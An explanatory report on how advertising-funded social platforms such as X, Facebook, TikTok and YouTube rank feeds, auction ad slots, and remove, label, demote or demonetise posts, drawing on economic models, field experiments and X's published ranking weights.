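# How advertising-funded platforms rank, promote and quietly limit content

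## Feeds, advertisements and moderation: the basic parts

Social media platforms such as X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube let almost anyone publish posts. Most users pay nothing, and advertisers supply most of the income. Each app shows its users a feed, which is a column of posts or a run of full-screen videos with advertisements at intervals. The oldest kind of feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most feeds now come from a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders posts for each user. Many of those posts come from accounts the user has never followed.

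The same companies moderate what people publish by writing rules about violence, nudity, harassment and spam and acting against posts that break them. Ranking and moderation run in the same software, so a post may reach few people because few wanted to see it or because the company limited it under a rule. Its author sees the same low number either way.

### Who owns and runs the platforms

Elon Musk controls X. He bought the company, then called Twitter, in 2022 and has since moved it twice between his own businesses (Fortune, 2026). His artificial intelligence company, xAI, acquired X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and held 85.1% of its votes in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's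 SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX joined the Nasdaq exchange in June, according to Sacra's investor profile, *SpaceX*. Musk remains in control because his special shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. X has about 550 million users, according to Social Media Today, which took the number from the filing.

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He too controls his company through shares with extra votes. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel used him as its example of someone people call an owner because he has control, however much of the stock he holds. Google, which is part of the holding company Alphabet, owns YouTube. Neal Mohan became YouTube's chief executive in 2023.

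A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over TikTok's American service on January 22, 2026, and Adam Presser leads it. A 2024 law had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the US app or face a ban, because members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the recommender to shape what Americans watch. The investors' announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists a 15% stake each for the private equity firm Silver Lake, the cloud computing company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and smaller investors hold the rest. ByteDance still owns and runs TikTok outside the United States.

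The deal also put the joint venture in charge of moderation policy and of retraining the recommender on US users' data, while the US arms of TikTok's global business handle advertising. Some American staff stayed with TT Commerce & Global Services, a separate company that remains under ByteDance, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*. So the company that moderates TikTok in the United States does not sell the app's advertisements, whereas Meta, Google and X do both jobs themselves.

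Officials disagree about how fully ByteDance has separated from the joint venture. ByteDance licenses the recommender to the venture, and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts argued in a letter to Presser that this is the continuing relationship Congress wanted to end. Markey (2026) had opposed the law itself as rushed. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in July that the venture works independently of ByteDance, but it relied heavily on a letter from the venture's general counsel for the facts of how the venture operates.

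### Selling places in the feed

An advertisement takes a place in the feed that an ordinary post could have filled. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta sells that place in an instant auction when a user opens the app, and it runs billions of these auctions a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Advertisers set their terms beforehand, and software bids for them. Meta's developer guide *Bidding* lists the main terms as a bidding strategy, a budget and a goal, which is the result the advertiser wants from the people who see the advertisement.

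Some advertisers pay for every thousand views, some for each click, and some only when a person buys something or signs up. Google's Display Network, which places advertisements on websites and apps, charges advertisers who choose to pay for such "conversions" only for those it delivers, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*. To compare these offers, the platform must work out how much money it can expect from showing each advertisement once.

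Suppose a bank offers one cent for a view and a swimwear shop offers $15 for a sale. If the software predicts that one in 500 people like a given user would buy, the shop's offer is worth $15 ÷ 500, or three cents a showing, and the shop wins the slot. For a user whose predicted chance is one in 5,000, the same offer is worth 0.3 cents, and the bank wins. Two people sitting side by side can see different advertisements because the platform has made different predictions about them.

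Real auctions also weigh quality. Meta combines the bid, the predicted chance that the user will respond and the quality of the advertisement into one total, and the advertisement with the highest total wins the place. Loomer (2025), who teaches businesses to advertise on Meta, explains that if money alone decided, rich advertisers with terrible advertisements would fill the feed and spoil it for users.

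The platform's income is roughly the number of advertisements it shows multiplied by their average price. Both depend on attention. If every fifth item is an advertisement and each earns three cents, a person who scrolls past 50 items sees ten advertisements and earns the platform 30 cents, while one who scrolls past 100 sees twenty and earns it 60 cents. A longer visit also leaves a longer record of engagement (likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time), from which the software learns to predict who will respond to what. The platform therefore depends on the posts between the advertisements to keep people looking.

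### The path of one post

An ordinary post might be a forty-second video by a swimming teacher about her town's public pool, which the council plans to close. She gives the yearly cost, calls the plan short-sighted and asks people to come to a meeting on Thursday.

The platform stores the video and runs classifiers on it. A classifier is a machine-learned program that estimates how likely a post is to belong to a category. For example, one classifier might estimate a 4% chance of nudity because the video shows people in swimsuits, and another might estimate an 80% chance that the subject is politics. When an estimate passes a threshold, the platform can label the post or act on it immediately, and it may send doubtful cases to human reviewers. User reports can trigger another check days later.

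The next step happens only when somebody opens the app, say a neighbour that evening. The platform holds far more posts than it could score before a feed appears, so a first program gathers a much shorter list of candidates, made up of recent posts from accounts the neighbour follows and posts from strangers that people with similar habits have enjoyed. The pool video makes the list because he follows the teacher. It might also make the list of a man across town who watches local news, but it never becomes a candidate for a teenager in another country.

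A second program, the ranker, then predicts what this viewer would do with each candidate, such as watch to the end or leave a comment, and combines the predictions into a single score. Filters remove posts he has already seen and posts from accounts he has blocked. They also drop, hide or restrict posts that carry certain safety labels, which engineers call visibility filtering. If the nudity classifier had wrongly flagged the swimsuits, the video could disappear at this step, however high its score. The order varies, and some platforms filter both before and after scoring. Finally, the software arranges the remaining posts and places the ads that won their auctions between them.

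The neighbour watches to the end and writes a comment. The platform records both and uses them in its predictions for the next viewer. If the first few dozen people had scrolled past instead, the video would have scored lower for everyone after them.

These steps run again for each person on each visit, so the video has no single position. Its reach, the number of people who see it, is the sum of thousands of separate outcomes. Any step can alter that total, so it matters who controls each one. In his letter, Markey asked TikTok's joint venture whether ByteDance licenses to it the functions for candidate generation, classification, eligibility filtering, ranking and moderation, and which company governs each. The answers would be hard to check by reading the code. Markey cited an estimate of two billion lines and a Justice Department official's statement that Oracle expected a review to take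 three years.

### Removal, labelling, demotion and demonetisation

A platform that objects to the pool video can do more than leave it up or take it down. It has four main tools, which differ both in what happens to the post and in what the author finds out.

| Action | What happens to the pool video | What the teacher normally learns |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The platform deletes it or blocks access, and nobody can watch it | A notice tells her, usually with the rule and often with a way to appeal |
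| Labelling | It stays up with a warning or added context, for instance that the council disputes her cost figure | She can see the label on her own post |
| Demotion | It stays on her profile, but the platform shows it to fewer people, or to nobody who does not already follow her | Usually nothing |
| Demonetisation | It stays up, but the platform withholds advertising income from it | Her earnings page shows it, if she belongs to a scheme that pays her a share |

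Platforms demonetise content largely because advertisers demand that their advertisements not appear beside content they think will harm them, a concern known as brand safety. Demonetisation does not affect the great majority of users, who earn nothing from their posts, but it can hurt a person who makes videos for a living more than a label does.

A platform may both label and demote the video, in which case the teacher sees the label and may assume the platform did nothing else. Users call a demotion a "shadow ban" when nobody tells the author about it. The term is loose and covers several techniques, from a lower score to complete absence from search results. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give authors reasons for demotions as well as removals, but most of the world has no such requirement.

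### Visible rules, invisible rules and ordinary low reach

A rule is visible when the platform publishes it and tells authors when it applies the rule to them. Suppose the teacher had put a councillor's home address in her caption. The platform would take the video down under its published rule against sharing private addresses and name that rule in its notice. She might think the rule silly, but she could cut the address and post the video again.

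A rule is invisible when the platform has not published it, has not notified the authors it affects, or both. The platform might have set its ranker to show fewer posts about local politics to people who do not follow the author, and told no one. More often, perhaps, a company publishes a general guideline, such as that it recommends "low-quality" posts less, and leaves authors to guess which posts it means. The teacher can then learn that the rule exists but not whether it affected her video, so she cannot correct the video or appeal. If the classifier made a mistake, nobody has a reason to look for it. Companies have one serious argument for secrecy, which is that spammers who learn exactly what triggers a demotion will adjust until they escape it. That argument is much stronger for hiding exact thresholds and signals than for hiding the existence of a rule about a subject, or for not sending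 a short notice to an author with a long and honest record.

A post can get low reach without any rule limiting it. If the teacher's videos usually get 2,000 views and this one gets 300, the ranker may simply have predicted, perhaps correctly, that few people would watch a video about a council budget. A penalty is a rule or label that lowers a post's reach below what the ranker's predictions would have given it. The teacher may suspect a penalty, but only the company can check, by rerunning the same evening with the rule switched off. If the video then got 2,000 views, the penalty had reduced its reach by 1,700 views; if it still got 300, the rule had made no difference.

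Ranking and deliberate demotion are not fully separate, because people at the company also design the ranker. If they decide that comments should count for less, posts that start arguments lose reach, even though nobody singled out a subject. This report therefore uses "topic suppression" only when posts get lower reach because of their subject or viewpoint, beyond what the audience's interest explains.

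Within days of TikTok's change of ownership, American users faced the teacher's puzzle on a large scale. They reported that videos critical of President Trump or the immigration agency ICE would not upload or drew no views, and many blamed the new owners. In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, published by Good Authority, Benjamin Guinaudeau and colleagues tracked public videos that mentioned ICE or Alex Pretti and Renee Good, who were both in the news after shootings. They compared these with videos that mentioned other political terms ("trump", "epstein") and non-political words such as "recipe" and "oscar". A rule against political content should have reduced posts and views for the political terms but not for the others. Instead, new posts on every subject fell almost to zero on January 25, the day of a reported server outage, and mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good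 recovered about 24 hours later. Total views fell and began to rebound in the same way for political and non-political terms.

This is good evidence that an outage caused the general collapse, but much weaker evidence about smaller effects. The researchers could count videos and views, but they could not see which videos TikTok recommended to whom, so they could not test the complaint that political posts had become less common in people's feeds. Their keywords also matched videos both friendly and hostile to Trump, so a penalty on anti-Trump videos alone, if it affected few enough of them, would not have visibly changed any curve in the study.

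## How advertising revenue pushes platforms toward engagement and toward limits

### What a few extra seconds are worth

The income of an advertising-funded platform is the product of four numbers:

users × time per user × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

Suppose 100 million people each spend half an hour a day on a platform. If it shows them 40 advertisements an hour and earns half a cent from each, it takes in 100 million × 0.5 × 40 × $0.005, or $10 million a day. If a change to the ranker then keeps the average person scrolling for 18 seconds longer each day, time on the platform rises by 1%. Revenue also rises by about 1%, or $36 million a year, without any new users or advertisers.

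The true gain would be somewhat smaller. Longer visits let the platform sell more ads, which tends to lower the price of each one, partly because people tire of repetition. In *Digital Media Mergers*, Katz and Allcott (2025) showed 120 groups of Facebook and Instagram users either one or two copies of the same week-long campaigns, and people clicked 28% less often on the duplicated ones. If the price in the example fell by 0.3%, the gain would shrink from 1% to 0.7%.

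A platform could also show more advertisements, and users would mostly tolerate them. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that advertisements made up about 13% of the items in Facebook feeds. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension, which hid 82% of the advertisements for some of them. This raised time on Facebook by only 6%. Platforms limit advertisements largely because extra slots lower the prices advertisers pay. Extra time on the platform also lowers prices, but it does not make the feed more crowded.

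In another branch of the same experiment, participants saw as many advertisements as before, but ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. Clicks fell sharply, and in the long run these participants spent 13% less time on Facebook. The record of what each person watches and clicks therefore raises the value of advertisements and makes them less of a nuisance.

### From revenue to a test for the ranker

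Product teams can't tell how one change to the ranker will affect a year's revenue, so they track metrics that move within days, such as time spent, number of visits, and how many people come back the next day. They usually test a new ranker by giving it to a random 1% of users and comparing them with another random 1% who keep the old one.

On the example platform, each group would contain a million people. If daily time varies from person to person with a standard deviation of an hour, the comparison has a standard error of about five seconds, so staff can tell an 18-second gain from chance. With a thousand people in each group, the standard error would be nearly three minutes and staff could not tell the gain from chance, so only a very large platform can tune its feed this finely.

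Platforms must weigh a change that reduces the time people spend on the app against a dollar estimate of the lost revenue. Few harms have a dollar estimate, and a two-week test misses a person who slowly comes to dislike the app and leaves the next year.

### A model of advertising against subscription

Time is only one of the four numbers. The platform also wants more users, and unpleasant posts can drive people away. In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) analyze how this affects a platform that aims only to make money.

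In their model each person has a position x between 0, the mildest, and 1, the most extreme, and writes posts of that kind. People are spread evenly along the scale. Posting gives a person a benefit of αx, so extreme people enjoy it more, and α sets how strongly. Reading is worth v at best, and every post more extreme than the reader's own takes something away from that. Milder posts do not bother anyone. The platform picks a cut-off, y, and removes everything above it. People above the cut-off stay away, because losing their posts costs them more than reading is worth. Everyone else joins if this total is not negative:

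U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

The last term adds up the annoyance from all the posts between x and y.

An advertising platform in the model earns a fixed sum per member, so it wants as many members as possible. Lowering the cut-off y loses the people at the extreme end but makes reading pleasanter, which brings in mild people who had stayed out. The mildest person who joins sits at x = −α + √(α² + y² − 2v), so each step down gains more people than it loses exactly when α is below √(2v). The platform then keeps lowering the cut-off until the mildest person of all has joined, at y = √(2v). When α is larger, the platform removes nothing, because mild people get so much less out of posting that attracting each one would take a great deal of removal.

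A subscription platform charges a fee, and the fee itself keeps mild people out. Those who remain mind extreme posts less, so the platform has less reason to remove anything. If it does remove posts, however, it cuts deeper, to y = √(2v/3), because it can give up some members and charge the rest more for a calmer feed. Setting v at 0.32 in the formulas gives these results:

| How much posting matters (α) | Advertising | Subscription |
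|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Removes posts above 0.80; the mildest 80% of people join | Removes posts above 0.46; the mildest 46% join |
| 0.6 | Removes posts above 0.80; the mildest 80% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 34% join |
| 1.0 | Removes nothing; the most extreme 83% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 39% join |

Advertising thus gives platforms a reason to moderate in more cases than subscription does, though not in all, and the resulting moderation is lax. In the first row, a cut-off of 0.67 would maximize members' combined benefit. The advertising platform sets its cut-off at 0.80 and keeps people whose posts annoy others more than they themselves benefit from the platform, because those people still count as members.

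Liu and colleagues also considered moderation software that mistakenly deletes some mild posts and misses some extreme ones. If people do not much mind having a post deleted, an advertising platform may prefer imprecise software even when better software is free, because its mistakes let some extreme users stay. Executives who blame weak moderation on immature technology may therefore have less reason to improve it than they suggest.

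These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, everyone agrees on which posts are more extreme, which is reasonable for gore or threats but not for party politics. A later version, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang's *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (2022), explicitly sets partisan content aside. Members also see every post that isn't removed, whereas a real platform can show a furious post only to people who will argue with it. This may be the most important gap, because a platform that ranks posts well can keep both mild and extreme members without removing much. The platform in the model also earns the same from a member who stays two minutes as from one who stays two hours, so it gains nothing from a nasty post that holds people's attention. Advertisers pay a fixed price whatever appears beside their advertisements. Counting time spent would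 probably weaken the case for limits, while letting advertisers object to what appears beside their advertisements would strengthen it.

Liu and colleagues looked for real-world support for the model by paying graders to code the written rules of 103 platforms. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both were funded mainly by subscriptions. Advertising-funded platforms tended to have looser rules than subscription-funded ones. Both findings fit the model, but written rules are a poor guide to enforcement, and the first finding rests on only two platforms.

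### Hostile posts and advertising income

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic posts hold people's attention, without asking any platform's permission. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install an extension in their desktop browsers. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without telling them.

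"Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader might leave the discussion. A classifier estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic, and the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second. This removed about 7% of what the platforms tried to show and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms' software received no signal that anything was hidden, and it kept offering both groups equally toxic material.

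Participants with cleaner feeds used the platforms less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9% less) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7% less). Their time on Twitter did not change measurably, though they opened it less often. They also saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day on Facebook (27% fewer), because they scrolled past about a quarter fewer posts in the feed, where Facebook places its advertisements. On Twitter they saw about 6% fewer, though the evidence for that fall is weaker. They clicked on fewer advertisements too, but the share of advertisements they clicked did not change. The researchers estimated that the two companies lost $440 over the experiment.

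Two other results explain why a platform would hesitate to reduce toxic content on its own. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so some of the lost time went to rivals. The toxicity of their own posts also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, which benefits other users but earns the platform nothing directly.

The study's participants were heavy desktop users and leaned more Democratic than Twitter users in general. When the researchers accounted for similarities between each person's days, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the loose 10% level, though the fall on Facebook held at 5%. Despite these weaknesses, the study is the cleanest evidence that hostile content makes money for platforms, because an analysis of the topics people saw found that almost nothing changed except the toxicity.

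A far larger experiment had a similar result but did not isolate the effect of hostile posts. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The app showed 2 million of them randomly chosen posts instead of the personalised feed, while 6 million others kept the usual ranker, which aimed to increase time spent. People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, defined as posts abusing India's Muslim minority. They also spent 35% less time on the app, so a product team would not launch the change. But the random feed also removed the religious, romantic and other posts that each person liked, so most of the lost time may have had nothing to do with hate. The people who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand reduced their time on the app the most, and they reported spending more time on other apps.

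### Advertisers who do not want to be seen there

Advertisers push platforms toward limits by reducing what they earn from certain posts. In the earlier example, a swimwear shop's bid was worth three cents a showing and a bank's was worth one. If the shop refuses to appear near a certain kind of post, the bank wins the ad space and the platform earns less. If the bank also refuses, the platform may earn nothing from that space.

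Advertisers and platforms have three common ways to keep advertisements away from risky posts. An advertiser can supply a keyword blocklist, which keeps its advertisements away from any post containing a listed word. Such lists are crude, since one that includes "drowning" would exclude both a news report about a death and a swimming teacher's lesson on preventing one. A platform can instead keep advertisements a few places away from posts that its classifiers flag as risky. This does not work for long videos, because the advertisement plays inside the video, so YouTube relies on demonetisation, running few or no advertisements on risky videos.

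YouTube built much of this system after *The Times* of London reported in early 2017 that well-known brands' advertisements were running on extremist videos. The British government suspended its YouTube advertising in March, and AT&T, Verizon and other large American advertisers followed. YouTube gave advertisers more control over where their advertisements appeared and in April stopped running advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views. The next January it raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. Many small channels lost their advertising income without having broken any rule, and creators called the episode the "Adpocalypse".

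The 2020 boycott of Facebook showed that a large platform may lose little when advertisers protest. Civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July because they thought it tolerated hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined. Facebook's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because it sold advertising to millions of small businesses that could not easily do without it.

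Twitter depended much more on big brands. General Motors and others paused their spending soon after Musk bought the company in October 2022, and Musk said the following July that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a watchdog group reported advertisements beside pro-Nazi content. Yet the average price of showing an advertisement a thousand times on the platform, which fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to figures that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite in their toxicity paper. They take this as a sign that advertisers react only weakly to toxic content. They may be wrong, because an average price doesn't reflect how many advertising slots a platform sells, and the company could have earned much less at the higher price.

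### The fight over brand safety in court

In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, and several large brands, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott through a federation programme called the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The federation closed GARM within days. A US judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, a month before the settlement reported in Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*.

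X settled with the federation in July, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026), but continued its case against the brands. In its appeal, X called their conduct an "unusually brazen group boycott", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). The Justice Department backed X a week later, as MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

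The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has had more success against the agencies that buy advertising for brands. The FTC (2025) let the agency group Omnicom buy its rival IPG for $13.5 billion on the condition that Omnicom not deny advertising to publishers because of their political viewpoint unless an individual client expressly tells it to. On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states filed a complaint accusing three more groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of using GARM and another trade body to agree on a common "brand safety floor". Sites that carried "misinformation" fell below this floor and risked losing all advertising income, according to the FTC statement quoted in MediaPost's *FTC* (2026).

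The three settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Havas, the last of the six biggest agency groups to settle, later accepted a similar order, which bars it from agreeing with others on common brand-safety standards. The FTC says a court has approved the order. Together, the six control more than $81 billion of US advertising purchases, according to the law firm Proskauer. Because every agency settled, no trial has tested the FTC's allegations.

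The orders target agreements, so a brand that dislikes war footage may still avoid it on its own. But a platform can ignore one cautious brand much more easily than a standard that six agencies apply to most of their clients. The orders will probably weaken the pressure for limits without changing the reward for engagement.

### When the two pressures collide

The pressure to keep people engaged and the pressure to satisfy advertisers often lead to the same decision. Spam and gore repel most viewers and most advertisers, so the platform loses nothing by removing them. The pressures conflict over posts that hold people's attention but that brands do not want their ads beside, such as furious political arguments.

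The revenue formula gives a rough way to settle such a case. On Facebook, hiding toxic posts reduced the number of advertisements participants saw by 27%, so the company would have had to charge 37% more for each remaining one to break even. On Twitter, a rise of about 6% would have been enough. These are crude estimates from a few hundred people, but 37% is a lot to expect from advertisers who may not notice the difference. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite research that found advertisers were unaware that their advertisements ran near misinformation.

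A platform can avoid choosing between engagement and advertisers by placing advertisements away from objectionable posts. An angry post keeps a user scrolling, and the advertisement appears three items later beside a recipe. This satisfies advertisers who care only about what appears next to their advertisements. It works much less well against a boycott like the one in 2020, whose organisers objected to funding Facebook at all.

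Platforms that share advertising income with creators pass both pressures on to them. YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising income from ordinary videos, so a creator earns more by holding viewers longer and less by putting advertisers off. From late 2022, YouTube limited or withheld advertising on videos with strong swearing in the first few seconds, so creators bleeped the words or moved them later. It lifted that restriction in July 2025 because advertisers could by then choose how much profanity they would accept.

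X's first scheme for paying creators, launched in July 2023, strongly rewarded engagement. It paid them for advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started an argument could earn more than one that readers agreed with but didn't reply to. Musk announced a limit that October, saying that posts corrected by Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, would no longer earn money. In late 2024, X replaced the formula with one based on engagement from its paying subscribers, which still gave creators a reason to be provocative.

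Limits can change what people write even when no money is involved. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes toxic posts from both political sides by the same rule. The remaining civil posts reach more people, including more opponents who dislike them simply for their side. Writers on the smaller side face more opponents than allies, so some stop posting, and the platform tilts toward the majority even though its rule is neutral. This result is theoretical, and it matters most where the two sides differ in size and strongly dislike each other.

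### Engagement as a sign of what people want

Companies defend engagement by arguing that people are the best judges of their own time. If someone watches a video to the end and comes back the next day, the simplest explanation is that they liked it, and a platform that ignored such signals would have to rely on its own taste instead. Kalra's experiment gives this argument some support. Many users abandoned the random feed, and those who had previously liked toxic posts shared a larger proportion of the few they still saw.

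There is also some evidence that hiding toxic posts can make users feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit while a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. On standard questionnaires, that group's anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same number of random posts from another group had no such effect. The group with toxic posts hidden also reported more loneliness, and most of the partisan posts they missed came from their own political side. The researchers think that people also learned from hostile posts what their friends were arguing about. This is one study of a few hundred people, but it gives reason to doubt that hiding toxic posts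 always helps users.

Time spent can still be a bad measure of how much users benefit. Many people open the comments on a nasty post they dislike to see how others have answered it, then regret the time they spent. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, the 2025 toxicity study found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. Participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read others like it. But they found posts with profanity and no hate more entertaining than the clean versions. A platform that counted only clicks would treat the hateful and the merely profane posts as equally welcome.

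Katz and Allcott draw on an earlier experiment that paid people to use Facebook and Instagram less. About 40% of the time participants spent on the two platforms was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. Platforms earn advertising income from those hours as well as from the hours people would miss.

A feed can also show less hostile content without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reported an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Americans on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. One feed showed fewer posts from the most prolific accounts and fewer posts likely to be toxic. It reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, researchers have to ask people whether they enjoy a platform, whereas a ranking system learns from what people do. It records a click on a hateful post as a success even if the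 person disliked the post.

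## How a feed scores posts

X is the best-documented example of how a ranker computes the score that decides a post's place in the feed. The company, then called Twitter, published much of the code behind its For You feed in March 2023 and updated it in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system, and on August 13 it added the weights that system uses, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The published code is incomplete, but it shows the order of the steps and the form of the score.

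### Gathering the candidates

When someone opens For You, X's software collects two sets of posts, according to the notes that accompany its code (X, 2026). A store called Thunder holds recent posts from all users in memory and returns those from accounts the viewer follows. A second component, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts for ones that suit the viewer.

Phoenix turns the viewer's record of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, and it turns every post into a list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for cooking and one for politics. A keen cook might have (0.9, 0.1), a recipe (0.8, 0.2) and a campaign speech (0.1, 0.9). The recipe would total 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, and the speech 0.18, so Phoenix would retrieve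 the recipe. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings.

Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the combined pool on X held about 1,500 posts in 2023, roughly half of them from followed accounts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put it at about 1,700 in the 2025 code. The software runs most of its filters on this pool before scoring the posts and checks for safety labels afterwards.

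### Predicting each action

In 2023 the main ranking model used several thousand facts that engineers had chosen by hand about the viewer, the author and the post, such as how often the viewer had liked that author's posts before. The 2026 model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released. X says it has eliminated every hand-built feature. The transformer learns from the viewer's past actions which posts the viewer will respond to.

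For each candidate post, the model estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of several actions. X's notes list fifteen. Eleven are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or pausing on the post. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

The model compares each candidate post with the viewer's history, not with the other candidates. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which posts it competes with, so X can store and reuse it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the August code, found that X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which would explain why refreshing the app immediately often brings back much the same feed.

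### The weighted sum

The software then combines the predictions into one score:

S = Σ w·p

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, w is the weight of that action, and Σ means adding up p × w for all the actions. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights and so decide the feed's purpose.

In 2023 Twitter's feed ranking gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Twitter published these weights separately from the code because it adjusted them often, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

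Suppose the candidate posts for one viewer include a recipe and a post that insults supporters of a political party. The model assigns the recipe a higher probability of getting a like from the viewer, and the insult a higher probability of getting a reply.

| Action | Weight (2023) | Recipe: probability | Recipe: points | Hostile post: probability | Hostile post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
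| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| Score | | | 0.205 | | 0.445 |

The hostile post scores more than twice as high, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. Replies account for 91% of its score. Some of those replies would be rebuttals, but the formula weights all replies equally.

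Li and Gao report that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. With the other two weights unchanged, the recipe scores 0.12 and the hostile post 0.19. The gap narrows, but the hostile post still ranks higher, and with these probabilities it would do so at any reply weight above 1.5.

Negative weights can reverse this order. In 2023 a report from a viewer carried a weight of −369, according to PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools and reproduced the list from X's repository. If the model predicts a 0.001 chance that the viewer will report the hostile post and no chance that they will report the recipe, the hostile post loses 0.369 points and falls to 0.076, below the recipe's 0.205.

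The two posts would have tied if the predicted chance of a report had been about 0.00065, or one in 1,500. At one in 2,000, the hostile post still comes first. The order therefore depends on the viewer and on how accurately the model predicts a very rare event. Someone who enjoys insults to that party will almost never report one, so for that person the penalty nearly disappears while the points for likes and replies remain.

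### Probabilities, not counts

People often read the weights as points that a post collects each time somebody acts on it. After the August release, Social Media Today repeated a reporter's summary in which a copied link was worth around 20 points, or 40 likes, and a reply around 5 points. Others divided the new weight for a user report (−234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

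The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that the next viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who already have. If the next viewer has, say, a one in ten thousand chance of reporting a hostile post, the report weight of −234 lowers its score by 0.0234. An earlier report from a stranger doesn't take off 234 points, and 10,000 past likes don't add 5,000. Past likes and reports can still matter indirectly, because the model learns from them and because many reports may set off a moderation check.

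Rare actions have large weights partly because they are rare. The blog post *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) and JOPR both cite an explanation in the code that each weight depends on the value of an action and how often people take it. People report so few posts that a report weight of −1 would rarely change the order of a feed.

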